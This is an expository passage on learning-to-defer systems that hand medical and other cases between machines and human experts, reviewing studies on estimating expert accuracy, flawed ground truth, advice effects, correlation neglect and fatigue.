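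Other methods fill in the missing answers. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) train a separate network to imitate each expert. Like Dawid and Skene, they use the EM algorithm, alternating between guessing the missing answers and retraining the networks. In one test, they deleted 70% of two human experts' answers for a set of tissue images. They then measured the team's accuracy, averaged over every possible division of work between the experts and the machine. Their method scored 88.4, and a simple one that skipped any expert without an answer scored 87.1. The score was 89.5 when no answers were missing.

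However, Nguyen and colleagues deleted the answers at random. In a handover system, the missing answers are those for cases where the machine is confident, and a network trained only on A's readings of hard scans has no good basis for predicting how A reads easy ones.

*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) presents a network that uses a few of an expert's past decisions to predict whether that expert will be right about a new image. The network needed as few as 20 labelled images per expert, but the experts were simulated. In the ten-class tests, each expert was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two, so two examples from each class are enough to identify the classes that expert gets wrong. A real expert's accuracy also varies within a class, and learning that pattern would take many more examples.

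### The noise in a handful of readings

Suppose five radiologists read a scan on which each has an 80% chance of being right. The share who are right has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/5), or about 0.18, so a result of 60% or 100% would be unsurprising. With the 26 readings per patient in Collab-CXR, the standard error would be about 0.08. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 64 radiologists.

Noisy accuracy estimates are most misleading when researchers use them to rank cases. Suppose every scan is equally hard, and on each one the machine has an 85% chance of being right and a radiologist 80%, so no scan should go to a radiologist. If five radiologists read every scan, all five will be right by chance on about 33% of them. A researcher might assign exactly those scans to radiologists, leave the rest to the machine, and score the result with the same readings. The radiologists would then appear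 to make no errors, and the team to be right on 89.9% of all scans. With new readings, the radiologists would be right on only 80% of their scans and the team on 83.4% of all scans, which is worse than the machine alone.

The perfect split that Raghu and colleagues calculated for eye photographs has this weakness. A fairer test uses some doctors' readings to choose cases and other doctors' to score them. Martin dealt with a similar problem when studying which radiologists gain most from AI. If a radiologist reads one X-ray unusually badly without AI, that reading lowers their measured ability and raises their measured gain. Martin therefore measured ability only on the other patients' X-rays.

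The same problem affects the choice between experts. One dataset used by Nguyen and colleagues has eight experts with similar accuracy. A simple handover method favored the expert with the best record on the available training data, which was one expert when all the answers were available and a different one when 70% were missing. The experts' accuracy on the training images was a poor guide to their accuracy on the test images.

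Extreme results also need adjusting towards the average. Suppose five experts like A read each of the clinic's scans, and the clinic knows that such experts are right on 95% of easy scans and 55% of hard ones. If only two of the five are right about a scan, it is almost certainly hard, so the best estimate of H(x) is about 56% rather than 40%. If all five are right, the best estimate is about 94% rather than 100%.

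*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes no such adjustment in an experiment with the noisy photographs that Steyvers and colleagues used. It treats the six or so labels for each photograph as the full range of answers a person might give. If people recognise a photograph 80% of the time, there is a 26% chance that all six labels are right, in which case the simulated person never gets it wrong. This is tolerable when averaging over thousands of photographs, but not when deciding who should label a particular one.

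### Scoring experts against other experts

More readings reduce the noise, but they don't help if the ground truth is wrong. Suppose a scan misleads 80% of radiologists, and the hospital takes the majority vote of five of them as the truth. The vote will be wrong 94% of the time, and another radiologist will agree with it about 77% of the time, so the hospital will record H(x) as about 77% when it is really 20%. On scans where radiologists are right 55% of the time, the same procedure gives 51%. Treating consensus as the truth therefore greatly overstates experts' accuracy on misleading cases and slightly understates it on cases where they do only a little better than chance.

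The result is even worse if the expert being tested sits on the panel. If all five panel members guess on a scan with two possible readings, each will agree with the majority 69% of the time.

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Rahimy, Karth and Peng, 2018) measured how far a majority vote can differ from a more careful standard. General eye doctors and retinal specialists graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, and the specialists' adjudicated consensus was the ground truth. The general eye doctors' majority vote differed from that consensus 193 times. Missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, caused 36% of these differences.

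The majority vote caught 83.8% of the cases of moderate or worse disease that the specialists identified, and an algorithm caught 97.1%. If the vote had been the ground truth, about one in six of these cases would have counted as healthy or mild, and the algorithm would have been marked wrong for catching many of them. The specialists' consensus is a better standard, but it is still an opinion and may favour other specialists who are scored against it.

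How often experts disagree is a poor measure of how often they are wrong. If two experts answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability H(x), they disagree with probability 2H(x)(1 − H(x)). This is 9.5% whether each is right 95% of the time or 5% of the time, so a low rate of disagreement can mean either that a case is easy or that nearly all experts get it wrong.

The best-known comparison between people and machines in image recognition had problems with both the people and the ground truth. In 2015, researchers at Microsoft announced that their network had surpassed human performance on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with an error rate of 4.94% compared with 5.1% for people. But *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) reports that the 5.1% came from one person, who had labelled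 1,500 photographs. A second person, who had practised less, was wrong on 12% of 258 photographs, so the human error rate depended on who was tested.

ImageNet also gives each photograph only one official label, although many photographs show several objects. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar and colleagues relabelled 40,000 photographs to allow more than one right answer, then tested five trained people. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the most accurate of the five.

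In medicine, researchers can sometimes check a diagnosis against a later outcome, but this can be misleading too. In the records that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, and doctors presumably didn't choose them at random. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI tool didn't find, a radiologist and the tool both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

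### Cases that look the same to an algorithm

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, avoid estimating H(x) one case at a time. They look for groups of cases that algorithms can't tell apart, and then test whether experts can. Their method starts with a class of algorithms, such as eight particular networks or all small decision trees. A group of cases S is indistinguishable if every algorithm f in the class satisfies

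|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where X is the information available to the algorithms, Y is the true outcome and α is a small tolerance. Within such a group, a higher prediction from any of the algorithms is almost no evidence of a higher outcome. If the experts' answers still tend to match the outcome, the experts are using something that these algorithms miss.

The method divides all cases into groups like this and fits a simple regression in each group to predict the outcome from the expert's answer. Let c be the covariance between the expert's answer and the outcome in one group. Alur and colleagues prove that the regression's average squared error in that group is lower than that of any algorithm in the class by at least 4c² − 2α. If c is zero, the expert's answer has no effect on the regression's prediction.

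They tested this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms that had done well in a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The majority vote of five radiologists was the ground truth, and three other radiologists took the test. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But for 148 patients (29.6%), all eight algorithms output "yes", and among these patients the radiologists could partly separate the true cases from the false alarms. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition.

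| | True cases found (of 106) | False alarms avoided (of 42) | Right answers (of 148) | Total cost if a false alarm costs twice as much as a missed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 | 84 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 | 65 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 | 73 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 | 75 |

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on these patients. They measured performance by the correlation between answers and outcomes, which rewards any ability to separate patients with the condition from those without it. Compared with the algorithms, two of the radiologists classified one more patient correctly and the third classified nine fewer. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, handing these patients over to the radiologists would achieve almost nothing. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a missed case, all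 three radiologists would improve on the algorithms. As in the study by Shah and colleagues, extra information does not necessarily improve the decision.

The source of that information is also uncertain. Five other radiologists set the ground truth, so the three may have done well partly because they share habits with those five. On the other hand, the three saw only the X-ray. A doctor who had also examined the patient might have added more, so Alur and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound.

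In a second test, people looked at photographs of groups that had tried to get out of an escape room and predicted which had succeeded. An algorithm was right 72.2% of the time, and the best set of participants 67.3%. But among photographs that the algorithm scored similarly, people's predictions still helped predict which groups had succeeded. The algorithm used only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people in it, so a stronger algorithm might pick up what people noticed.

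The escape-room result shows that people can be less accurate than a machine overall and still notice something it misses. Nalisnick and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer from machines' higher accuracy on ImageNet that people have no important hidden information about its photographs.

### How finely the system must know the expert

In a handover system, a component called the rejector chooses who decides each case. In the version that Nalisnick and colleagues analyse, the rejector estimates H(x), the expert's accuracy on case x, and hands the case to the expert if the estimate is higher than the machine's confidence. The estimate is calibrated for a given grouping of cases if it equals the expert's average accuracy within each group, but a calibrated estimate can still lead to bad choices about who decides.

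Suppose half of the clinic's 200 hard scans are of children and half are of adults. The machine is right on 70% of each group. A children's radiologist is right on 95% of the children's scans and 55% of the adults', which averages 75%. If the chooser groups scans only as easy or hard, it estimates the radiologist's accuracy on the hard ones as 75%. This estimate is perfectly calibrated and higher than the machine's 70%, so the chooser gives the radiologist all 200, and the number of right answers rises from 140 to 150. If the chooser also groups scans by the patient's age, it gives the radiologist only the children's scans, and the number rises to 165.

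Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, ignoring ties, the choices are the best possible exactly when the groups separate the cases the expert should take from those the machine should keep. They conclude that the groups must become finer as the expert's knowledge becomes finer. In the limit, the chooser would have to learn so much of what the expert knows that the expert might no longer be needed.

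That conclusion is a little too strong as a general rule. If an expert is better than the machine on every case, the chooser doesn't need to group cases, however subtle the expert's knowledge is. The chooser's job is hard when the expert's strengths and weaknesses alternate from one small group of cases to the next. Knowing who is better at reading a type of scan is also much easier than knowing how to read it.

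Dividing cases into finer groups requires more data. A clinic needs about 300 readings in a group to distinguish an accuracy of 75% from one of 70%, since the standard error is then 2.5 percentage points. If it splits those readings evenly between ten smaller groups, the standard error in each rises to about 8 points.

Even unlimited data isn't enough if the chooser lacks relevant information. Suppose the radiologist has each patient's age but the system doesn't. The system can't separate children from adults, so it can get at most 150 of the hard scans right instead of 165. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this kind of gap disappears only if the hidden information never changes who is more likely to be right. When it does, they suggest combining the two answers instead of choosing between them.

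In this example, the clinic could add the patient's age to the system's input. It is harder to record what a doctor notices while talking to a patient. Tests that give experts only the images do not measure the advantage they get from such information. Some of the radiologists in Collab-CXR assessed the same patients both with and without the clinical history, so researchers can use that dataset to measure how much H(x) depends on the history.

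## How advice, workload and handover change human accuracy

A hospital usually measures a radiologist's accuracy before it installs a handover system. Once the system is running, the radiologist gets mostly difficult scans, may see the machine's answer first, and may know that the machine's confidence was low. Any of these could change H(x), the radiologist's chance of being right on a given scan. The usual handover rule compares the machine's accuracy with the H(x) measured before installation, so it could send the radiologist scans that they no longer read more accurately than the machine.

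In the experiments that have measured such changes, they range from almost nothing to about 15 percentage points.

### Showing people the machine's probability

Agarwal and colleagues define V(x) as the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated machine probability of x. This x is a probability, unlike the x in H(x), which is the case itself. V(0.5) is therefore people's average accuracy over all cases shown with a probability of 50%, whether people find them easy or hard.

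They estimated V in an online fact-checking experiment. Each of 1,501 US adults judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, which gave 45,030 judgments. About 65% of the statements were true. Next to each statement, participants saw a calibrated probability that it was true, produced by GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, which had no internet access. Participants could look things up online, and they earned more for correct answers.

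Participants were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as the machine alone would have been (73.3%). When the machine gave a statement a 50% probability of being true, participants were right 62% of the time, while the machine's answer would have been no better than chance. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy the machine. They also took about 40% less time when the probability was 100% than when it was 50%.

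Participants often failed to follow the machine's confident predictions because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing distrust of the machine would raise it by only 0.1 points. An earlier study found that radiologists distrusted the machine and weren't overconfident, so V may be quite different for doctors.

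A designer can use V to predict the accuracy of an untried system. Suppose the machine decides the statements it is confident about, and people decide the rest without seeing its individual predictions. They know only that 57% of the statements they get are true. Their predicted accuracy is V(0.57), or 64%. Agarwal and colleagues made such predictions for several systems and checked them in a second experiment, with 80,000 judgments from new participants.

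| System | Accuracy expected from the first experiment | Accuracy in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides confident cases, people see its prediction on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Machine decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its prediction | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
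| People decide everything without the prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All five predictions were within 1.6 points. The third prediction is the result of the first experiment, so the drop to 72.3% shows how much accuracy can vary between two groups doing the same task.

The second experiment also directly tests the assumption that H(x) is fixed, meaning that people are as accurate when they see predictions as when they don't. For the system with three probability levels, that assumption failed in two of the three groups of statements.

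| Machine's probability that the statement is true | Level people saw | Accuracy without the prediction | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 24% | 61% | 73% |
| 40% to 68% | 57% | 64% | about 64% |
| Above 68% | 81% | 74% | 78% |

A fixed H(x) would have been 12 points too low for the statements that the machine rated as probably false, but about right for the middle group, where the machine's rating was uncertain. A handover system would send people the statements in that middle group, so the fixed H(x) would have worked reasonably well for handover in this experiment. It would have failed to predict people's accuracy when they got advice on every statement.

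### When the same probability means different things

V makes its own fixed-accuracy assumption, that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, however the machine arrived at it. A displayed 70% might come from statements the machine rates at exactly 70%, or from an equal mixture of statements it rates at 50% and 90%. Under this assumption, people are equally accurate on both sets.

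This can fail when people and the machine have the same information. In the extreme case, where each person has exactly the machine's information, a person who sees 50% on the screen is right half the time if that information gives no clue to the answer, but always right if the 50% is an average over statements that the information shows to be true and statements it shows to be false.

In the fact-checking experiment, people's information overlapped only slightly with the machine's. The correlation between their assessments and the machine's was 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. People who saw no predictions were still right 1.6 points more often than V implied, probably because the statements the machine was confident about were also slightly easier for people. If people's information had been identical to the machine's, the gap would have been about 6 points.

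A radiologist and a machine looking at the same scan probably share much more information than these fact-checkers and GPT-4o did. So a hospital should be cautious about using V to predict how well its radiologists would do under a new system, even if it estimated V from their own readings.

Agarwal and colleagues also used V to estimate the effect of a better machine. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, is right on 86.4% of the statements when it can search the web. With Sol, the best system would hand over 13.9% of statements and be only 0.4 points more accurate than the machine alone, compared with 45.5% and 2.3 points with GPT-4o. If people decided every statement with Sol's probability on the screen, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

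Nobody judged statements with Sol's help, so the estimate assumes that people would respond to a probability of 90% from Sol exactly as they did to one from GPT-4o. Errors in the ground truth also matter more with a machine this accurate. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of the Sol answers that were counted as errors and found that the official label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If those 20 are typical, Sol's real error rate is about 5% rather than 13.6%.

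### The message that comes with a case

A person who is handed a case learns something about it from the handover, even if the system hides the machine's answer. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested how much this matters. Participants judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Many did not, because wind or heat had set off the camera.

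Each of 198 online participants judged 80 photographs that the system would have handed over. With each photograph, they saw a message that the machine had deferred, the machine's prediction, both, or neither. The table shows how often they were right. The two approximate figures are calculated from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
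| Not told that the machine deferred | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Told that the machine deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people about the deferral raised their accuracy by about 3 points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants took the message as a sign that the photograph was difficult, and so concentrated harder. They didn't analyse how long people spent on each photograph, so this remains a guess.

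Showing the prediction lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points overall. When people did not see the deferral message, the prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the machine got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. Shared difficulty explains the imbalance. People who saw neither the prediction nor the deferral message were right on about 66% of the photographs the machine got right and about 51% of those it got wrong. A correct prediction could therefore help only on the 34% of photographs that people would otherwise have gotten wrong, while an incorrect one could mislead them on the 51% they would have gotten right.

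If one in six people who disagreed with the machine switched to its answer, whether or not it was right, accuracy would rise by 5.6 points on the first group of photographs and fall by 8.4 points on the second. Both figures are close to the observed changes.

The same reasoning gives a simple formula for any task with two possible answers. If people switch in a fixed share s of disagreements, their accuracy changes by

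s × (machine's accuracy − person's accuracy),

with both accuracies measured on the cases where people see the prediction. Switching helps when only the machine is right and hurts when only the person is right, and the difference between those two shares of cases equals the difference in accuracy. So the prediction helps if the machine is more accurate than the person on those cases.

The Serengeti result is less general than it looks because Bondi and colleagues chose the 80 photographs so that the machine was right on exactly half. Unaided people were right on 58.4% of them. The machine was right on 57.7% of all the photographs that the system would have handed over, so its predictions might have done less harm in real use.

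In the 1,000-case example, the machine is right on 70% of the hard scans. If the clinic showed the experts the machine's answer and they switched to it in one out of six disagreements, expert A's accuracy on those scans would rise from 55% to 57.5%, and expert B's would fall from 95% to 90.8%. Since B is the only one of the two the clinic should be sending scans to, it should hide the prediction from B.

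B might lose less than this, because s is not fixed. In the Serengeti experiment, seeing the prediction raised agreement with the machine by 11.6 points when people had little confidence in their own answer, but only 4.5 points when they had more. A specialist who is usually right may also be confident enough to ignore the machine. Bondi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people lost trust in a machine after seeing it make mistakes, so s could change over time.

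### A reading aid that helped some readers and hindered others

Advice can have an effect even when the average change is zero. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a trial in which 50 readers each examined the same 180 mammograms twice, once with a program's marks and once without. Sixty of the mammograms showed cancer. The original analysis had found no significant difference between the two conditions.

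The reanalysis measured a cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it when reading without the program. It measured a reader's skill by the share of cancers they recalled for further tests, minus the share of healthy patients they recalled. It then separated the six most skilled readers from the other 44, and the 15 most difficult cancers from the other 45.

| | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
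|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked by the program | 82% | 27% |
| Found by the 44 other readers, unaided | 90% | 29% |
| Found by the 6 most skilled readers, unaided | 92% | 40% |

With the program's marks, the 44 readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, or about 32 more detections in nearly 2,000 readings. But the six most skilled readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the difficult cancers, or about 13 fewer detections in 90 readings.

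The program failed to mark 11 of the 15 difficult cancers, so a likely explanation is that skilled readers took the absence of a mark as reassurance. Two further experiments by the same team support this. When the program had missed many of the cancers in a set of mammograms, readers found significantly fewer cancers with it than without it. In the 2003 model of such a program, which Povyakalo and Strigini developed with Alberdi, readers also depended on the marks most when the cancer was difficult.

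The 14.5-point figure is much less certain than the general pattern. Povyakalo and colleagues describe their method as exploratory, and they separated the six readers from the rest after seeing where the program seemed to do harm. They also chose the six partly for doing well in the unaided session. Some of that success was probably luck, so those readers could be expected to do a little worse in the other session anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the skill measure had no statistically significant relationship with the share of cancers that readers found. But the p-value was 0.08, close to significance, so this is weak reassurance.

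If the pattern is real, a hospital can't account for the program's effect by adding the same amount to every reader's H(x), because the size and direction of the change depend on both the reader and the cancer. Accuracy fell for the readers a hospital would most want for its difficult cases.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Advice can be harmful when the machine and the person rely on the same information, even if the person trusts the machine exactly as much as its accuracy justifies. Suppose a doctor sees a shadow on a scan and thinks it may be a tumour. The machine then reports a probable tumour because of the same shadow. A doctor who treats this as an independent second opinion will become too confident. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

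In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) worked out when a machine's advice does more harm than good. In their model, a person and a machine both estimate an unknown number, such as the size of a tumour. Each has some clues, and the overlap λ is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. Precision, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error, measures how much each party knows. We write p₀ for the precision of what both know beforehand, p_H for the precision of the person's clues and p_M for the precision of the machine's.

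The average squared error is 1/(p₀ + p_H) for the person alone and 1/(p₀ + p_M) for the machine alone. For a person who sees the machine's estimate and ignores the overlap, it is

1/T + 2λp_M/T², where T = p₀ + p_H + p_M.

The first term is the error there would be if the two sets of clues did not overlap. The second is the extra error from overlap, which arises because there is less new information and the shared clues are counted twice.

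The table gives an example with p₀ = p_H = 1 and an overlap of 60%. The last column shows the error of a person who correctly accounts for the overlap.

| Machine's precision | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with advice, ignoring overlap | Person with advice, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.459 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

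Advice from the weakest machine makes the person slightly less accurate. With advice from the middle machine, the person is more accurate than either is alone. Advice from the strongest machine also helps, but that machine alone is more accurate than the advised person. Someone who allowed for the overlap would do better with advice in every row, and would slightly outperform even the strongest machine.

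Amin and colleagues prove that advice always helps if the person already knows less than half of the machine's information. If the share already known, λ, is above one half, advice helps only if the machine's precision is higher than (p₀ + p_H)(2λ − 1), which is 0.4 in this example. When λ is high enough, a person with advice can never do better than both the person alone and the machine alone. If p₀ and p_H are equal, this happens once λ reaches 75%.

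They also conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice as machines improve, unless people get better at using the advice. That follows from the model, but the model assumes that people know how accurate the machine is, never learn from experience and have only one bias. The fact-checkers in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had a different bias, giving too much weight to their own information. Their evidence overlapped little with the machine's, so they had little shared evidence to count twice.

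The theory suggests an easy improvement: have the program point out what the doctor may have missed. Such a program has a lower overlap than one that gives a general verdict on the scan. For this reason, Amin and colleagues recommend training machines to predict what people miss.

### Tiredness

Handing over a case also uses up some of the person's attention. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* models a person's accuracy as a function of n, the number of cases they have already received in the session. Accuracy first rises from a starting level to a peak as the person warms up. After that, it follows

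accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + exp(k(n − n_mid))),

where base is the level that an exhausted person falls to, n_mid is the point at which about half the decline has happened, and k sets how steep the decline is. In a session of 200 cases, one of the paper's example experts would start at 80%, peak at 95% after five cases, and fall to about 73% by the hundredth and 53% by the 130th.

Each case sent to the expert makes them slightly less accurate on all later ones, so the system can no longer decide each handover separately and should save the expert for cases where they help most. In the paper, a program learns to do this by trial and error. Its inputs are the current image and the number of cases already handed over, and it has to keep the total number of handovers within a set range.

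The table shows results for three kinds of simulated expert on a set of small photographs. Each method was trained on the type of expert it would face. The scores are the team's accuracy, averaged over different shares of cases handed to the expert.

| Simulated expert | Best method that ignores tiredness | Fatigue-aware method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Tires gradually | 73.1 | 76.9 |
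| Falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases | 67.4 | 72.4 |

Allowing for tiredness made little difference when the expert stayed accurate, but added 4 to 5 points when accuracy fell a lot. The test favours the new method because the simulated experts tired according to the type of curve the method was designed for. The simulated expert is also equally accurate on every image at any given moment, whereas a real person might keep reading the easy scans correctly and make more mistakes only on the hard ones.

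The paper takes one realistic curve from earlier research on mammograms, in which the share of cases that radiologists correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings without a break. A fall of that size could reverse a handover decision. Suppose a new expert at the clinic starts the day 75% accurate on hard scans, compared with the machine's 70%, and loses 12 points at a steady rate over 100 scans. If H(x) is fixed at 75%, handing over all 100 scans should add 5 correct answers. But the expert becomes less accurate than the machine after about 42 scans, so handing over all 100 would give about one fewer correct answer than leaving them to the machine. Handing over only the first 42 would give about one more.

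### Changes that follow no set pattern

People may also improve after a break or have a bad afternoon for no obvious reason. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* therefore lets the system learn from past sessions how accuracy changes, without assuming that the change follows a particular curve. A network with a memory processes the images in order and, when deciding about the next one, also uses whether the expert was right on the last case they received, if that answer has been checked.

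The paper tested this with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell over time like that of three crowdworkers who had labelled photographs. The system gained 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points over a method that ignored time. Because the simulated experts' accuracy depended only on time, the researchers also replayed the crowdworkers' actual answers in their original order. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last could be chance, with only 200 answers per person. The replay is still better evidence than simulation alone, because real answers also depend on how hard each photograph is.

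Most of the gain came from knowing when accuracy usually changes. Removing all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert did something unexpected. For example, it added 0.58 points when one crowdworker's accuracy suddenly dropped by 15 points. If a hospital's radiologists tire predictably, it could therefore get much of the benefit from a schedule based on past records.

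They may do so in practice. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. But the paper's own test with chest X-rays exaggerated the changes found in a study of radiologists, to make differences between the methods easier to see. The gains in that test are therefore weak evidence of how much a real hospital would benefit.

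### How wrong H(x) can be before it matters

An error in H(x) does harm only if it changes who gets the case. If the estimate is wrong by 3 percentage points, the system can choose the less accurate of the person and the machine only when their accuracies are within 3 points of each other, so the wrong choice lowers accuracy on those cases by at most 3 points. If those cases make up a fifth of the clinic's work, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.6 points. An error of 12 points on the same cases could reduce it by up to 2.4 points.

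Expert B is 25 points more accurate than the machine on the hard scans. The changes measured in these studies would reduce the benefit of handing those scans to B, but none is large enough to make it a mistake. An expert with only a 5-point lead could lose it within a morning.

A fixed H(x) is therefore a usable approximation for choosing whether the person or the machine should decide a case when people don't see the machine's prediction, sessions are short, and one is more accurate than the other by more than about 10 points. Under these conditions, the deferral message's effect of about 3 points is small enough to ignore. The approximation can fail in long sessions, because tiredness alone can lower human accuracy by 10 points or more.

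This approximation is poor for forecasting how accurate people will be once they see the machine's predictions. Even when its error doesn't change the handover decision, the forecast is wrong by the same amount, which reached 12 points in the fact-checking experiment. A hospital that plans to show predictions should measure its radiologists' accuracy while they can see them, and include scans from the end of the shift.
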